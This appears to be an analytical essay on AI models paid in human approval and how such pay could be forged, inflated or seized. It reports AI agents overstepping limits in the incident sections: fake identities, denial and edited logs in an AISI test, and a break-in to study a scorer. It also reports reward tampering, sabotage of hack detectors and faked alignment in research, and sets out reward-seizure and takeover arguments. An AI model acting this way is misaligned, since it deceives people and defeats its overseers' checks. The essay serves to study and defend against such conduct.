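One of the largest known frauds of this kind came before modern chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments before it repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

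About 8.5 million of the comments came from a campaign that broadband companies funded to support the repeal. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), the broadband companies hired marketing firms to find supporters and paid them more than $4 million, or about 50 cents a comment. James said in a statement carried by WBFO (2021) that the marketing firms lured people to their websites with freebies, took their identities and made up their responses. Her office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

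Another 9.3 million fake comments supported the rules. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Because so many comments on both sides were fake, neither the total nor the balance between the sides was a good measure of public opinion.

James's investigators traced the comments through company emails, invoices, bank records and data. Her report appeared more than three years after the repeal vote. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reported that three marketing firms then gave up $4.4 million in penalties and profits. The providers had paid about that much for the comments, so a penalty of this size would deter only a firm that expected to get caught nearly every time.

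A forger can inflate the count of public comments without writing extra ones. Until 4 September 2026, the US government's comment website asked people who attached a file how many persons or organisations it represented, and added whatever number they typed, up to 999,999, to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tried this on one proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal, about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. Marcum and Haddad don't know whether their work led the agency that runs the site to remove the question.

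### Campaigns that may have used AI

In recent cases, officials have struggled to establish whether AI wrote a letter or whether the named sender had agreed to it. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its agenda items normally attract a handful of comments, but this plan had drawn more than 20,000 emails in opposition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The district's security staff asked a small sample of the named senders whether they had sent or authorised the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

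Three of the five people who replied disowned their emails. With so few replies, the true share of disowned emails could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. CiviClick's chief executive said that AI had not written the letters and that the senders might have forgotten them. His account could be true, since he said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, and it needed only about 4% of them to respond.

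Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But by the campaign organiser's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the plan, so it's hard to know whether the emails changed the result.

Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area also said they hadn't written letters that an industry campaign had sent in their names, though the group behind the campaign denied using AI. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes how some people disowned emails sent in their names to support a North Carolina gas pipeline.

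None of these cases proves that AI wrote a forged letter, but it matters more that the people named as senders disowned the letters. Officials who looked only for machine-written prose would reject a letter that a resident had asked a chatbot to tidy up, even though she meant what it said, and would accept a forgery that somebody had typed by hand under a stolen name.

California's new law on AI in public comments, SB 1159, sets roughly the right limits. It forbids people to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). Agencies don't have to treat messages from bots as if people had sent them. Residents can still use AI to improve their own letters if they don't write much more often than an ordinary person would. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159*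 (2026), the bill has been signed and became law on 30 September.

The law clarifies that bots have no right to speak at school board meetings, but it doesn't make them easier to recognise. Agencies may use verification tools, and the Bay Area's air district has said it may replace emailed comments with a web form.

### Swarms of invented neighbours

Two thousand forged letters might fool a council. Filling the town's online groups with fake residents could also change what real residents think.

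Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, that groups of AI agents could fake public support. The agents in a malicious swarm have lasting identities and memories, and pursue shared goals while varying what they post. They adapt to people's reactions, work across several platforms and need little human supervision. Older bots were easier to catch because their accounts behaved suspiciously alike.

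The article calls the result "synthetic consensus". The swarm's accounts appear unconnected, but they express the same view in different communities and like one another's posts. People judge partly by what their peers seem to think, so some of them adopt the view and pass it on. Because the fake peers have changed real people's opinions, an honest poll taken afterwards could find a real majority in favour.

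Schroeder and colleagues stress that a crowd's judgment is useful only if its members judge independently. A standard formula shows how quickly that usefulness disappears. If n opinions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With ρ at 0.1, the town's 2,000 letters are worth about ten independent ones. If one operator decided what they would all say, ρ is 1 and they are worth a single letter.

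The article is a policy argument, not an experiment, and most of it is forecast. It describes the ways swarms could harm democracy as conditional. It cites some past events, including deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. It also cites pro-Kremlin websites that seem to exist mainly so that AI developers' software will collect them as training data. But it gives no example of a full swarm changing public opinion.

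One of the article's own examples gives reason for doubt. During Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation relied on human workers, who were slower and more expensive than AI could be, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. This is reasonable, but cheaper posts don't necessarily reach more people. Schroeder and colleagues also accept that people may become more sceptical or move to smaller groups and verified news sources, and that platforms have a reason to act before too many users leave.

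Residents probably can't tell whether a neighbour is an AI by chatting with them. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with an AI, and decide which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona, and 36% of the time when they didn't. A swarm's operator would supply a persona. An invented neighbour would have to pass as human for much longer than five minutes, but models have improved since the study.

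Schroeder and colleagues would look for accounts whose behaviour is too closely coordinated to be a coincidence, rather than judge whether the posts are true. But real campaigners also coordinate and often post in bursts. A council that is too quick to suspect a swarm may dismiss real residents as bots, and the trial's opponents would have a reason to encourage that mistake.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

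An AI has already invented people to put pressure on a real person, though on a much smaller scale. The case appears in *Incident Report* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in an AISI test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Seven models made 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them over its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35.

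In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code.

According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), one of the agent's accounts posed as another human user and endorsed the change. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned for this endorsement to look independent. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of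 real-world harm.

One AI faked support from several people to influence a real gatekeeper, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI says the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. An assistant that needs a council's approval to get a credit is in a similar position, because it also depends on someone else's agreement.

The agent needed one approval to solve a puzzle, so the incident doesn't show that being paid in approval would lead an AI to fake support. It also doesn't show that inventing supporters works, since the maintainer refused.

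It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the website was probably real but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. This only partly excuses them, because agents also behaved this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

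The 10 runs out of 122 don't give a reliable rate either. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left. When AISI published its report, it was still arranging an independent review by METR. Anthropic has said it also plans to assess the transcripts.

The maintainer could judge the code directly, regardless of how many people praised it, but the town council is trying to find out what residents want, so it has to ask them.

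The institute could choose letters at random and contact the named senders, using contact details from the electoral roll, not the letters. It should keep trying until most of them answer, or it will have too few replies, like the air district, which got five. If 200 people answer and 20 disown their letters, the true share of forgeries is probably between 7% and 15%, or about 130 to 300 of the 2,000 letters.

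Even if all the other letters are genuine, they are weak evidence of what the roughly 18,000 adults who didn't write think. To learn what residents think, the institute needs to poll a random sample of them, though even a favourable result doesn't count as permission.

### Consent that is real but empty

The residents' consent may be worth little if they didn't understand the proposal or couldn't afford to refuse it, even if every letter is genuine and they vote in favour.

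People often agree to things they haven't read. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. The terms of service would have taken about 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Nearly all agreed to the terms, and 98% missed clauses including one that gave up their first-born child as payment. The assistant could exploit this by disclosing every risk of the trial somewhere in a 400-page document.

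The philosopher David Hume described the other problem in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), where he argued that staying in a government's territory doesn't show consent to its rule if people have no real choice to leave. We might as well say, he wrote, that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. If the institute ran the town's only clinic and residents thought that refusing the trial would close it, they would be in a similar position, even if nobody threatened them.

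An assistant paid in consent can gain by making its proposals harder to understand and towns more dependent on the institute. It can do both without forging a signature or making a false statement, so the institute should find out whether residents could have refused, whether they knew the alternatives, and whether they would give the same answer later.

The institute can check whether residents could have refused by measuring how much of their support comes from fear of losing the clinic. Suppose it decides to keep the clinic open whatever happens. It then surveys 400 residents and tells a random half of them about this decision before asking whether they approve of the trial. If 45% of those told approve, compared with 80% of the others, fear of losing the clinic accounts for about 35 points of the support, give or take 9. The institute should then tell the whole town about its decision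 before the vote.

To find out whether residents know the alternatives, the institute can ask a sample of them to explain in their own words what the trial involves, its main risk and what else the town could do. The town might, for example, host a smaller trial or wait for results from elsewhere. Someone other than the assistant should write the list of options, because the assistant could make its own proposal look unavoidable by leaving one out.

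If most people can't answer the quiz questions, the institute should explain the proposal again and postpone the vote. It should not discard the ballots of people who did badly, because that would let whoever wrote the questions decide whose votes count.

The institute can also repeat the survey several weeks later, with no contact between the residents and the assistant in the meantime. Support that depends on one persuasive conversation should fade, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, though a few weeks may be too soon to see all of the change. The second survey shouldn't remind people of their earlier answers, since many participants in Wu's study accepted and defended choices they hadn't made.

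People may change their answer because they have learned something new, or repeat it because they still have no real choice. Hume's passenger would agree to stay on board every morning until the ship reached port. The institute should therefore repeat the question only after it has dealt with the fear of losing the clinic, and before the first patient takes the drug, while a refusal can still stop the trial.

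## Judging whether the AI could take control of the supply

Residents can stop a trial only while somebody enforces their refusal. Suppose the assistant runs the software that draws the panel by lot, counts its votes and updates the accounts, and the institute has let go the staff who did this work. The assistant then no longer has to persuade anybody. It can redraw the panel until it finds nine people who approve of everything, or stop asking for approval. The institute can cancel a forged credit once somebody notices it, but after a seizure there may be nobody left who can undo what the assistant did.

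### The box and the camera

The best-known argument that an advanced AI would try this comes from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They explain it in an article for The Conversation with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives whatever the camera reads as its reward. The argument then runs as follows:

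1. To get more reward, the agent has to work out what its rewards depend on. Every past reward has matched the number on the box, and every past reward has also matched the number that the camera saw.
2. The two numbers have always been the same, so past data can't tell the agent which one matters. Unless it started out with a strong conviction, it should take both explanations seriously.
3. The explanations recommend different actions. If the box matters, the agent should improve the world. If the camera matters, it should put a high number in front of the camera.
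4. A rational agent therefore looks for a cheap test, such as writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it between the box and the camera.
5. The agent receives a reward of 1, whatever the box displays. The box explanation is now false, and the agent sets about keeping a 1 in front of the camera.
6. Something could always damage the camera, such as an asteroid or a person who wants the paper removed. Extra energy can always reduce that risk a little further, so the agent competes with people for all the energy there is.

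The test can refute the box explanation, but no observation can refute the camera explanation, because the agent's reward is always whatever the camera sees. At the institute, the panel's verdict corresponds to the box, the accounts program to the camera, and a single credit that the assistant writes into its own account to the piece of paper.

The test can be worth running even if the agent thinks the camera explanation is unlikely. Suppose the agent expects 1,000 more rewards, and honest work keeps the box at 0.6, for a total of 600. Holding up the paper takes one turn away from useful work. If the box explanation is right, the agent loses 0.6. If the camera explanation is right, it gets 1 every turn from then on, a gain of 400. The test is therefore worth running if the agent gives the camera explanation more than about a 1 in 670 chance of being right. If it expects only ten more rewards,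 the possible gain is 4, and the chance has to be above 13%. These figures leave out any penalty for getting caught with the paper, which would give the agent a reason to look for a test that nobody would notice.

The argument rests on six assumptions. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through them and discusses how they could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
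|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for what it observes | It never tries to explain its rewards, because it isn't trying to get them |
| It understands what learning costs and what it brings, and acts rationally on that | Its designers make it wary of untried actions, or keep it close to what a person would do |
| It has no strong initial bias against the camera explanation | It has only ever known a chessboard, so "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than any explanation that involves a computer |
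| The test is possible and costs little | It cares only about its next few rewards, or it has stopped learning |
| An agent with enough ways to act can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out | Its designers seal it in a room with its human operator until the task is over |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one if winning is possible | People turn out to be harder to outwit than expected |

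*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) shows how the second assumption could fail. It describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible explanation predicts. In the example, honest work brings 600 under either explanation, while using the paper brings only 599.4 if the box matters. The pessimistic agent therefore leaves the paper alone, provided it still considers the box explanation plausible.

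Cohen doubts that such exceptions will be common enough to protect everyone. If people build very advanced agents without trying to avoid the problem, he gives at most a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails for each of them. This is his own estimate, not a result of the 2022 paper. He also limits the argument to AI capable of taking over the world. He expects an AI of human ability to pose such a danger only by helping to build better ones.

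That limit offers the institute little reassurance, because an AI without the extraordinary power needed to win a contest for the world's energy might still be able to control one account with just a password. The first five steps could lead a fairly ordinary system to interfere with its credits long before the sixth became possible.

### Why a clean record may mean little

The possibility of seizing its reward can affect the assistant's behaviour even if it has never tampered with that reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares such an AI to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. The training works while the cub is small, but once the bear is grown and understands its own strength, it can take the fish out of the trainer's hand.

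They argue that an AI could reach the same conclusion by reasoning, even if its trainers watch it so closely that it never gets a chance to tamper. If it understands how computers and reinforcement learning work, it can see that each past success ended with a high number in some memory location. It can then predict that writing a high number there itself would bring more reward than any task.

The AI can also predict that people would switch it off if they caught it tampering. An agent that wants as much reward as possible over the long run would therefore do best to wait until it can tamper safely. Until then, it has a reason to stay in operation, gain influence and hide its intentions. Bengio and colleagues add that the eventual gain could be so large that the agent would pursue ordinary rewards in the meantime only to avoid suspicion.

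If this argument is right, the institute can learn little from a year of honest credits about what the assistant would do with the accounts password. But no amount of good behaviour could count against the argument, so the case for believing it has to rest on other evidence. The argument also assumes that the assistant wants reward and plans far ahead. An assistant that expects the institute to replace it next month, and doesn't care about its successors, gains nothing from a plan that takes a year.

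### Whether trained systems want reward

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that training has to produce such an agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser will take the reward and leave the pizza. An agent that learned to love pizza because pizza once brought reward will eat the pizza and give up the reward, and it has no reason to hold a piece of paper in front of a camera.

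In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay to training methods, such as PPO, that reinforce whatever behaviour preceded a reward and don't give the agent a separate model of the world to plan with. Cohen and his co-authors analyse an idealised agent that plans with a learned world model. The two sides are therefore partly discussing different systems, and much of their dispute is over which kind future AIs will resemble.

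Cohen answers the objection in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. The agent can't do well unless it treats the score as evidence, experiments to find out what raises it, and then does more of that. His opponents reply that people manage this with hunches about what counts as success, which they revise as they play. Cohen says this amounts to the same thing when the score measures success, and that an agent that finds the strategy useful in new games would at least consider it elsewhere.

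People also learn from rewards, but most don't devote their lives to stimulating the brain's reward system. Turner's side takes this as evidence that learning from reward needn't create a desire for it. Cohen thinks the comparison fails because people also have many innate drives, such as sexual attraction.

The video-game example makes a persuasive case that a good all-round agent must be able to chase a score when a task requires it. But it doesn't show that the agent would still want the score if someone offered it the score without the game, which is the choice in Turner's definition.

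More recent evidence somewhat strengthens Cohen's case. The promise-breaking model in Højmark and colleagues' experiment and the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol both suggest that training can make a model care about scoring well, but neither shows that a model would be content with a score nobody had awarded.

Cheating on tasks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most recorded cheating exploits a poor measure without tampering with the measurement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves the term "wireheading" for such tampering.

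An older experiment did give a model the chance to alter the measurement. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks it could cheat on, first by flattery and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then let it edit a copy of the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model without the training never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

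That was the first good evidence that small dishonesties could generalise to reward tampering without any training in it. But the rate was tiny, and the researchers had designed every step of the series. Bengio and colleagues describe the behaviour as a weak form of tampering in an engineered scenario, which seems fair. The model is also several generations old.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study closer to real training. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. Once it had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded:

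- When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.
- When they asked it a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning showed an intention to appear better aligned than it was in about 50% of responses.

Ordinary RLHF afterwards made the model behave well in conversation but not in some programming work. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

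The sabotage result should worry anyone who plans to let an assistant help maintain the checks on its own work. At the institute, an assistant that had learned to pad its reports might also weaken the program that looks for padding. The effect of the instructions, however, suggests that the model didn't sabotage the detector only to protect its future scores, since permission to cheat should then have made little difference. It seems more likely that the model had learned to act like a system that breaks rules, and that with permission, cheating no longer broke a rule.

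So a designer can't count on a trained AI being indifferent to its reward, and can't count on it wanting reward either.

### The agents that went after their scorer

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to learn how a program was scoring them. OpenAI was running the agents through a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident.

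In a separate investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed mainly interested in understanding how the scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers.

The scorer was software, not a human supplier. The agents didn't capture anybody whose approval they needed, so we can't tell from the incident how they would have treated a panel of patients. The incident resembles the fourth step of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, in which the agent investigates what its reward depends on, but it doesn't establish the later steps, in which the agent settles on the signal and defends it. An agent might study a scorer to get the score or to learn what the task requires.

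The incident counts against a common safeguard, the assumption that each copy of an institute's assistant would have to discover a weakness in the accounts for itself. If the copies can find a way to talk to each other, one discovery is enough for all of them. It would also be unwise to treat agreement between copies as independent confirmation that nothing is wrong.

### When there is nothing to seize

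Seizing something makes sense only if it can be taken, and some things don't exist until somebody provides them. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work worth trading for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or the outside of tall buildings. Humans can't take this work by force, because if they killed the ants and took their crumbs, nobody would clean the pipes. Grace is replying to people who expect the worst from powerful AI, who often remark that humans don't trade with ants.

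She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might clean a small cafeteria's floor for $5, while human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. She thinks the trade doesn't happen because people can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them. An AI can talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle.

Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can do, which would leave people with less to offer AI than ants could offer us. Paying AI in goods that humans supply, such as votes, is supposed to avoid this problem. An AI can't steal next year's votes today, because nobody has cast them yet.

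An assistant that would settle for credits, or for votes that members sign under threat, may not have to earn approval if it can seize the accounts or the panel. Only an assistant that wants members to approve freely and with the facts has nothing to gain from seizing either. Similarly, an AI can copy every diary entry the institute already holds, but it can't copy what patients will feel in the future.

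*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) turns this reasoning into a series of games in which a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people wants their zinc. People are in a weaker position in each game than in the one before.

| People's position | What the AI does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Trades | Punishing costs people less than letting the theft pass |
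| They can't punish it, but can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes some of the zinc | The AI is patient enough |
| They can't punish it or leave | Taxes them, and never trades | The AI is patient enough |
| They face an AI that has only one chance to take from them | Pays in advance | The AI is patient enough |

Patience here means a high discount factor, which is the value today of receiving 1 unit a period from now. In the second and third games, the AI compares taking everything once with taking a moderate amount every period. Suppose taking everything brings 10 units now but only 2 in each later period, because people leave or stop mining. Taking a moderate amount brings 6 every time. The AI gives up 4 units now to gain 4 in every later period, and it will do so if its discount factor is at least 0.5. The general condition is

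δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where S is the gain from taking everything, s is what theft brings afterwards, T is the gain from taking a moderate amount, and δ is the discount factor.

In the third game, the monopolist avoids catastrophe only in the sense that it keeps people alive and productive. It does so because it wants their future output, and it gives them nothing in return. Thompson accepts that the same logic could describe a slave owner. For a panel, the equivalent would be an assistant that looks after the members well enough to keep them voting but no longer does any research they asked for.

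In the last game, the AI has no future relationship to protect. It would take any large stock of zinc that people mined, so they mine only what they need themselves. Stealing that small amount would bring the AI almost nothing. It can either ignore people and look elsewhere, which is worth I, or pay them now for zinc they will mine later, which is worth E when it arrives. It pays in advance if its discount factor is at least I/E. For example, if I is 3 and E is 5, the discount factor must be at least 0.6.

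A panel could bargain like this more easily than miners could, because it has no stock of approval to hide and can withhold its next vote by staying at home. An assistant that wants the vote would have to do the research first, and the institute already pays it only after the research is done.

In the model, the AI can steal, trade or ignore people, but it can't counterfeit, which is the kind of cheating that matters most for such a scheme. Leaving out counterfeiting makes sense for zinc, because a fake metal wouldn't work in a factory, but an AI may be able to make a convincing imitation of approval. Suppose the imitation has a net value of 4 to the AI. The AI then compares the later trade with 4 instead of 3, and pays in advance only if its discount factor is at least 0.8. If the net value is more than 5, even a perfectly patient AI won't pay in advance. Withholding the good protects people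 only as long as the AI can tell a fake from the real thing and cares about the difference.

The last game also treats humanity as a single player that can decide to stop producing. In practice, nine panel members, or eight billion people, would all have to keep to the agreement even when the AI offers any one of them a good deal to break it. The game also leaves out the possibility that a much stronger AI could take back its advance payment. People would be safer if the payment were something the AI couldn't take back, such as a cure they had already received.

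Thompson warns that making a powerful AI short-sighted could backfire, because a short-sighted AI has less reason to leave people anything. The risk is smaller while people can still punish theft, since a weak assistant can't take everything. By the time people can't punish theft and the risk grows, it may be too late for the designers to change anything.

### Cornering the supply without force

An AI can also gain control of a supply without seizing it. It corners the supply when its share becomes so large that it decides who gets the good and on what terms. If people supply the good, the AI would do this by becoming their main employer, adviser or companion, and each of them may have gladly joined the arrangement.

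Suppose the assistant becomes good enough to run the institute's businesses, and these become the largest employer in the town of 20,000 adults. The panel still consists of nine people drawn by lot. The lottery is perfectly fair, but the chance that most members depend on the assistant for their income rises quickly:

| Adults who depend on the assistant | Chance that at least five of nine members do |
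|---|---|
| 4,000 (20%) | 2% |
| 8,000 (40%) | 27% |
| 12,000 (60%) | 73% |
| 16,000 (80%) | 98% |

Some of those members would vote against the assistant anyway. But although a lottery protects the panel from an assistant that tries to choose its judges, it doesn't help if most of the possible judges already need the assistant.

Advice can have a similar effect even when no money is involved. If most residents ask the assistant to explain medical research to them, they will judge its reports using ideas they learned from it. An AI companion has a different advantage, because a lonely patient may not want to disappoint it. In each case the person casts a real vote and may be sincere.

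*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen to a whole society without any AI planning it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Firms need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers, so both have reasons to care what people want.

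If AI does the work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. People who lose their wages have less to spend, so firms cater less to their tastes. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' cooperation less. These changes reinforce one another, since companies that gain from replacing people can use the money to influence the rules.

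The institute would face the same pressure. If reading by panel members accounts for $900 of a report's $932 cost, a rival without a panel can produce the report for $32. The director may lose her funding to that rival even if she believes in the panel.

The supply of competent judges can shrink too. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. If students stop training as pathologists because a machine will soon read the slides, in 20 years few people will be able to tell whether the machine reads them correctly. The institute could still find nine willing voters, but perhaps not nine whose judgment was worth much as evidence, and it would have to ask the assistant to explain the reports to them.

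Labour's share has long been stable even though earlier machines took over a great deal of human work, which is some evidence against this argument from incentives. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines did narrow tasks and left people to move on to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all mental work at once. Whether that is true will become clearer as AI spreads, but if a designer waits for labour statistics to settle the question, the panel may be gone by then.

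An assistant with good intentions might still interfere with the panel. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a theoretical paper by a single author, argues that an AI that wants people to be well has a strong reason not to harm them but may still want to stop them from overruling it. The people who can overrule it are usually a small part of the population whose welfare it counts. If it adds up everyone's welfare equally, capturing those few people lowers the total very little.

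The nine panel members are 0.045% of the town's adults. Even if capturing the panel destroyed everything good in those nine lives, an assistant that added up welfare in this way would go ahead if it expected to serve the town more than 0.045% better as a result. The harm would cancel out a 1% improvement only if about 200 people held the veto and the assistant had to ruin all their lives to remove it. Winning over nine people with favours would do far less harm.

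Clark points out that an AI has less reason to take control of its overseers if it thinks they might be right. An assistant that expects the panel to catch its mistakes would lose that valuable check by capturing the panel, and this loss doesn't shrink as the town grows. But a very capable assistant may come to believe, perhaps correctly, that it makes fewer mistakes than the panel does.

The institute can look for cornering long before a vote goes wrong. Each year it can ask residents whether they rely on the assistant for their income, most of their medical information, or daily company. It can also count how many people in the town could check a report without the assistant's help.

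A harder test is to switch the assistant off for a month. Staff would have to draw a panel, count its votes and update the accounts by hand, and patients would have to get advice from somebody else. If the clinic has to close after three days, the panel already has little power to refuse the assistant, even if the specification says otherwise. The institute should choose the month itself and tell the assistant as late as possible, because an assistant that helps plan its own absence can make the test go badly.

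## Choosing a reward that is hard to forge, inflate or corner

Even if the clinic gets through its month without the assistant, the institute can still decide what it pays the assistant in and how it issues the payment, and those decisions affect how easily anyone can cheat. A credit issued whenever a member clicks "approve" at home gives people more ways to cheat than one issued after a signed vote in person. Governments have faced a similar choice for centuries, because money also becomes useless if people can fake it or issue too much of it.

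### What banknotes get right

A shopkeeper has a second or two to check a banknote, so designers choose features that people recognise at once but that forgers need expensive equipment to copy, such as raised ink and watermarks. Serial numbers can expose a fraud even when every other feature is genuine. In 1925 the swindler Artur Alves dos Reis used forged papers to persuade the Bank of Portugal's London printers to print extra notes for him, and inspectors exposed the fraud when they found duplicate serial numbers. An AI assistant could similarly try to get an honest clerk to record credits for a panel meeting that never happened, so each credit needs a number that matches a particular vote.

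Genuine notes can still lose their value if the issuer prints too many. Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844 let the Bank of England issue £14 million in notes against government debt and other securities, and required gold or silver behind every note beyond that. But the government let the Bank exceed the limit in the crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866, so the limit held only when the government chose to enforce it. The institute's rule of one credit per majority vote would be just as weak if the director could add panels whenever the assistant ran short of credits.

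The comparison with banknotes fails because persuasion can change a person's vote but not the value of a note. A shopkeeper only needs to know that a $20 note is genuine. A panel member can pass every identity check and still vote for a bad report because the assistant deceived her. Notes also have to be transferable to be useful, but if votes were transferable, people could buy them.

### Eight properties to look for

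If the institute can trace each credit to a particular person, a forger has to explain who gave it. An auditor can choose credits at random and look for the signed ballots behind them. If 5% of the credits are forgeries, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Members have to give up some of their privacy for this check, and it fails if a credit is traced to an account that someone other than its owner controls.

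A limit of one unit per person stops the assistant from inflating its support with invented people. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests measuring the strength of such a limit by what a second, third or hundredth identity would cost an attacker. Ideally, a person's first identity is free and no more can be bought at any price. The institute could pay testers to try registering twice and record what it costs them. The limit also requires checking that every applicant is new, which may exclude people without identity documents.

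Patient attackers can get round the limit if applicants choose when to take the check. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) points out that one person can then take it under one identity on Monday and another on Tuesday. Checking everyone at the same time prevents this, because nobody can be in two places at once, but an attacker can still hire other people to take the check.

If members can't transfer their votes, the assistant can't corner the supply by buying them up. The institute could send undercover buyers to see whether anyone will sell. The drawback is that a member who falls ill can't send her sister to vote for her. The rule also doesn't stop someone from paying a member to vote a certain way.

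It is hard to prepare answers to unpredictable questions. The chair could pick an experiment from the records during the meeting and ask each member to explain what it found. Testers can check this safeguard by submitting last month's answers. The questioning takes time, and some members will dislike it. It also stops working online once a machine can answer live. According to NASCUS's *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap 'Full Identity Packs' Undermine Biometric Security* (2026), criminals can buy an identity scan with a matching selfie for about the price of a takeaway meal, and use software that imitates a camera to get past live video checks. The institute should therefore ask its questions in person.

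Approval should also be quick to check and hard to forge, because busy people skip slow checks. To test this, the institute can time its checkers and ask outside experts how much a passable fake would cost to make. A well-designed digital signature does well on both counts because software can verify it in a fraction of a second and nobody knows a practical way to forge it without the signer's secret key. The institute would have to issue the keys and replace lost ones, and anyone who stole a member's key could sign anything in that member's name.

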